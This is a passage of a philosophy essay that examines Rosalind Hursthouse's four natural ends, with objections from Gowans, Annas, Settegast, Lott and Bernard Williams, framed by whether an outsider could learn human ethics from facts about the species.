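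One could apply the ends directly as a criterion. The islanders survive, their population is stable, they enjoy themselves and their community runs well. Launching a boat would risk the crew, and the survivors would have to be fed. So the islanders' indifference seems to meet the criterion. Settegast reports that Christopher Gowans objects to Hursthouse along these lines, arguing that a straightforward application of the ends won't produce anything like our morality, and in particular won't support universalism, the view that every human being matters morally. Hursthouse could say that the sailors belong to the species too, but the human species will continue without them. She could also say that the relevant group is all of humanity, but she doesn't specify the group's size in her list.

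If this reading is correct, an outsider could learn human norms fairly easily once it knew which enjoyments were good. But if Gowans is also correct, the outsider would report that the islanders had nothing to be ashamed of. Settegast thinks that Gowans has misread Hursthouse, and that Hursthouse meant the four ends to guide ethical argument, not to replace it with something close to a technical procedure.

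Julia Annas takes the ends to be limits that biology sets on practical reason. On her reading, reason has to work with human nature as a carpenter has to work with the grain of the wood. An outsider could learn about these limits from medicine and psychology. It could warn the islanders that a plan to raise their babies without affection would go badly. It couldn't tell them whether to launch the boat, because human beings can either rescue strangers or ignore them. It would also have to be careful about calling something a limit, since an observer in 1700 might have said that slavery was one.

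Annas raises objections to this view herself, and Settegast concludes from them that limits of this sort can't tell us which reasons are good. If parents can't help loving their own children best, telling them to stop is useless. But it doesn't follow that they have good reason to love them best, any more than our inability to live for 300 years shows that we have good reason to die sooner.

Settegast himself proposes that the ends belong to ethical reasoning itself. He compares them to what Wittgenstein called hinge propositions, which people don't normally prove or doubt because they rely on them to prove or doubt other things. If the islanders argued about the boat, they would talk about the drowning men, the families waiting for them and the danger to the crew. If one islander opposed the rescue because the number of sailors was odd, the others wouldn't see how that was a reason at all,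 even a weak one. According to Settegast, the ends describe in very general terms what gives ethical claims their point.

People don't need to have the ends in mind when they act. A woman who pulls a sailor out of the water does it because he is drowning, and it would be strange if she did it for the continuance of the species. But on Settegast's reading, acting on good reasons by its nature contributes to the ends, and this partly explains why the reasons are good. Hursthouse can therefore answer Copp and Sobel that the ends bind us because they are part of how human beings reason, not because nature imposes them on reason from outside.

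The answer is ingenious, but it is hard to believe that ethical reasoning has to rest on exactly these four ends. A hermit who gives up marriage, comfort and company to save his soul seems to be reasoning about how to live, and people who don't share his faith can follow his reasoning. They can also follow Singer's when he counts the suffering of hens. Settegast notes Hursthouse's claim that other ethical theories contain traces of the four ends, and freedom from pain is certainly prominent in Singer's theory, though he doesn't limit it to human pain. If the framework is loose enough to include both Singer and the hermit, it can hardly show that impartial benevolence isn't a virtue.

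An outsider could learn such a framework by studying many ethical arguments. It would then recognise, as the islanders do, that the odd number of sailors is irrelevant, and it would know what the islanders ought to be discussing. But it couldn't tell from the framework alone whether they should launch the boat, because the framework doesn't specify how much weight to give the sailors' lives against the danger to the crew.

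### Replacing one belief at a time

A further problem is that the test relies on beliefs about how human life goes, which Hursthouse doesn't count as statistical findings. Settegast quotes her description of them as "ethical but non-evaluative". The belief that lies destroy trust, for example, contains no judgment that anything is good or bad, but people hold it as part of an ethical outlook.

Settegast explains that human beings help create such facts by how they choose to act. The more people choose to rely on each other's word, the truer it becomes that honesty brings friends and partners, so a survey can record only what they have chosen so far.

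According to *A summary of Chapter 11 Objectivity*, Hursthouse thinks that our disagreements with our sexist ancestors come from different beliefs about what women are like, and that we have access to many facts that they lacked. A man in 1800 who thought that women couldn't do mathematics could have supported this by counting mathematicians. But hardly any women had been taught the subject, so his count would have reflected their lack of teaching rather than their ability. When women gained access to universities, counts of the same kind refuted him. Hursthouse is right that a survey of how people live can mislead, but observation also helped correct this mistake once women could study the subject.

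Hursthouse argues that people who revise an outlook plank by plank, like the sailors in her analogy, could replace all of it over time. This is her reply to the worry that they will just tidy up the prejudices they grew up with. According to Settegast, the four ends are supposed to guide these revisions. When a belief comes into question, people can ask whether living by it allows them to realise all four ends together.

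Suppose someone thinks compassion is a virtue and sees nothing wrong with eating eggs and chicken. She then learns how most farms keep hens. She can't easily give up her belief about compassion, since too much else depends on it, so she changes her mind about what she eats. She may now agree with Singer about farming, but she got there from ordinary compassion, without having to stop loving her own children best. Her case fits Hursthouse's remark that compassion may well require vegetarianism. In *Environmental Virtue Ethics*, Hursthouse considers a similar defence of the belief that we must radically change how we treat nature, one that reinterprets familiar virtues and vices.

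An outsider could do much of this work. It could tell the woman about the farms and point out that she would never let anyone treat her dog that way. It would find it harder to decide which of two conflicting beliefs someone should revise. Suppose a father believes that every child's suffering matters equally, and also that he should comfort his own child before helping a stranger's. An outsider could show him that these beliefs are hard to combine, and he could remove the tension by giving up or qualifying either one. Most fathers would qualify the general principle, because they are much less sure of it than of what they owe a crying child. An outsider with only a list of his beliefs would have no grounds for preferring one revision to another. It could ask him how sure he was of each belief, but then it would be recording his confidence, not judging whether it was justified.

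Hlobil and Nieswandt explain why more research wouldn't solve this by itself. To pick out flourishing human beings to study, a researcher must already know something about which reasons are good. If she included the contented slave-owner in her sample, she would draw the wrong conclusions. They think people acquire this knowledge through moral education, especially habituation, which means practicing good conduct until it becomes second nature. Empirical research can then add to what people know, for instance about human emotional needs.

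They see nothing troubling in this, and for human beings they may be right. But it means that an outsider can't get to ethics from bare facts about the species, because it needs some sound ethical judgement first. That judgement needn't come from a human childhood. People could correct a machine's judgements about reasons and excuses thousands of times, which would be a kind of practice. It would still differ from a child's learning to share a cake, because the child has to give some of the cake away.

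### Williams's doubt

Hursthouse's test assumes that a human character could serve all four ends at once. Settegast points out that this is less certain for us than for other animals, because we can consider each end separately and their demands can conflict. The philosopher Bernard Williams doubted that human powers and needs could ever be in harmony. In a passage quoted in Lott's *Does Human Nature Conflict with Itself?*, he says that human beings are "to some degree a mess". He notes that the species is recent and suggests that its symbolic and cultural capacities developed so fast that perhaps no way of life will entirely satisfy it.

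According to a review of his work in The New York Review of Books, Williams concluded that the Aristotelian argument fails without Aristotle's belief in natural purposes, unless its account of human nature is really an ethical theory in disguise. Hursthouse could reply that her account is openly ethical, but she would still have to show that the virtues it recommends fit together.

Lott argues that a description of a life form can serve as a standard for individuals only if it is consistent. If having one virtue meant lacking another, everyone would be defective, and an outsider would have no good human being to describe.

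Ordinary conflicts between virtues don't threaten the standard. Lott quotes Foot's point that a man isn't less charitable because his respect for other people's rights limits how he will help someone. A more serious problem would arise if a person could become good in one way only by becoming bad in another. Courage in war, for example, might require a hardness that left soldiers unable to be tender with their children.

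Lott replies to Williams that a miserable history shows only that people have failed to live well, and that individuals can fail without the standard being wrong. He also doesn't think that evolution settles the matter. It may explain why human beings tend towards aggression as well as compassion, but a tendency isn't a virtue, and virtues are partly for correcting bad tendencies. This is a good answer about aggression, but it doesn't resolve the case of the soldier, because people admire his hardness and call it a virtue.

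Hursthouse, who denies that history is a neutral test of whether people can flourish, answers Williams in another way. In a passage quoted in *A summary of Chapter 11 Objectivity*, she says that if we were "just a mess", anyone who flourished would be an extraordinary accident. There would then be no point in looking for virtues, a view she calls complete moral nihilism. She thinks anyone who tries to live better already assumes that harmony is possible, much as a scientist assumes the universe is intelligible. She regards this assumption as a form of hope, and giving it up as despair.

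One objection in the notes is that this amounts to rejecting Williams's view because it is too depressing. That is a little unfair, since the comparison with science is an argument. But Hursthouse seems to be answering a stronger claim than the one Williams made. He said that we are a mess *to some degree*, and that no way of life is likely to be *entirely* satisfactory. People can keep trying to live better as long as some lives are better than others, just as a doctor can keep treating patients who will never be completely well.

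In her 2012 paper, Hursthouse argues that doubts based on our evolution challenge ethical thought in general rather than Aristotelian ethics in particular. Lott's point about consistency suggests that these doubts threaten Hursthouse's view more than some others. A utilitarian, for example, can look for the least bad arrangement of human life without supposing that the virtues fit together.

Hursthouse's appeal to hope is also of little use to an outsider. If people are entitled to believe in harmony because they couldn't otherwise think about how to live, an inquirer that isn't living a human life isn't entitled to that belief on the same grounds. It could assume harmony provisionally and search for a character that served all four ends. But if she is right that history can't be evidence against harmony, it is hard to see how history could be evidence for it. The outsider would have to leave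 open whether there was a single standard of human goodness to find.
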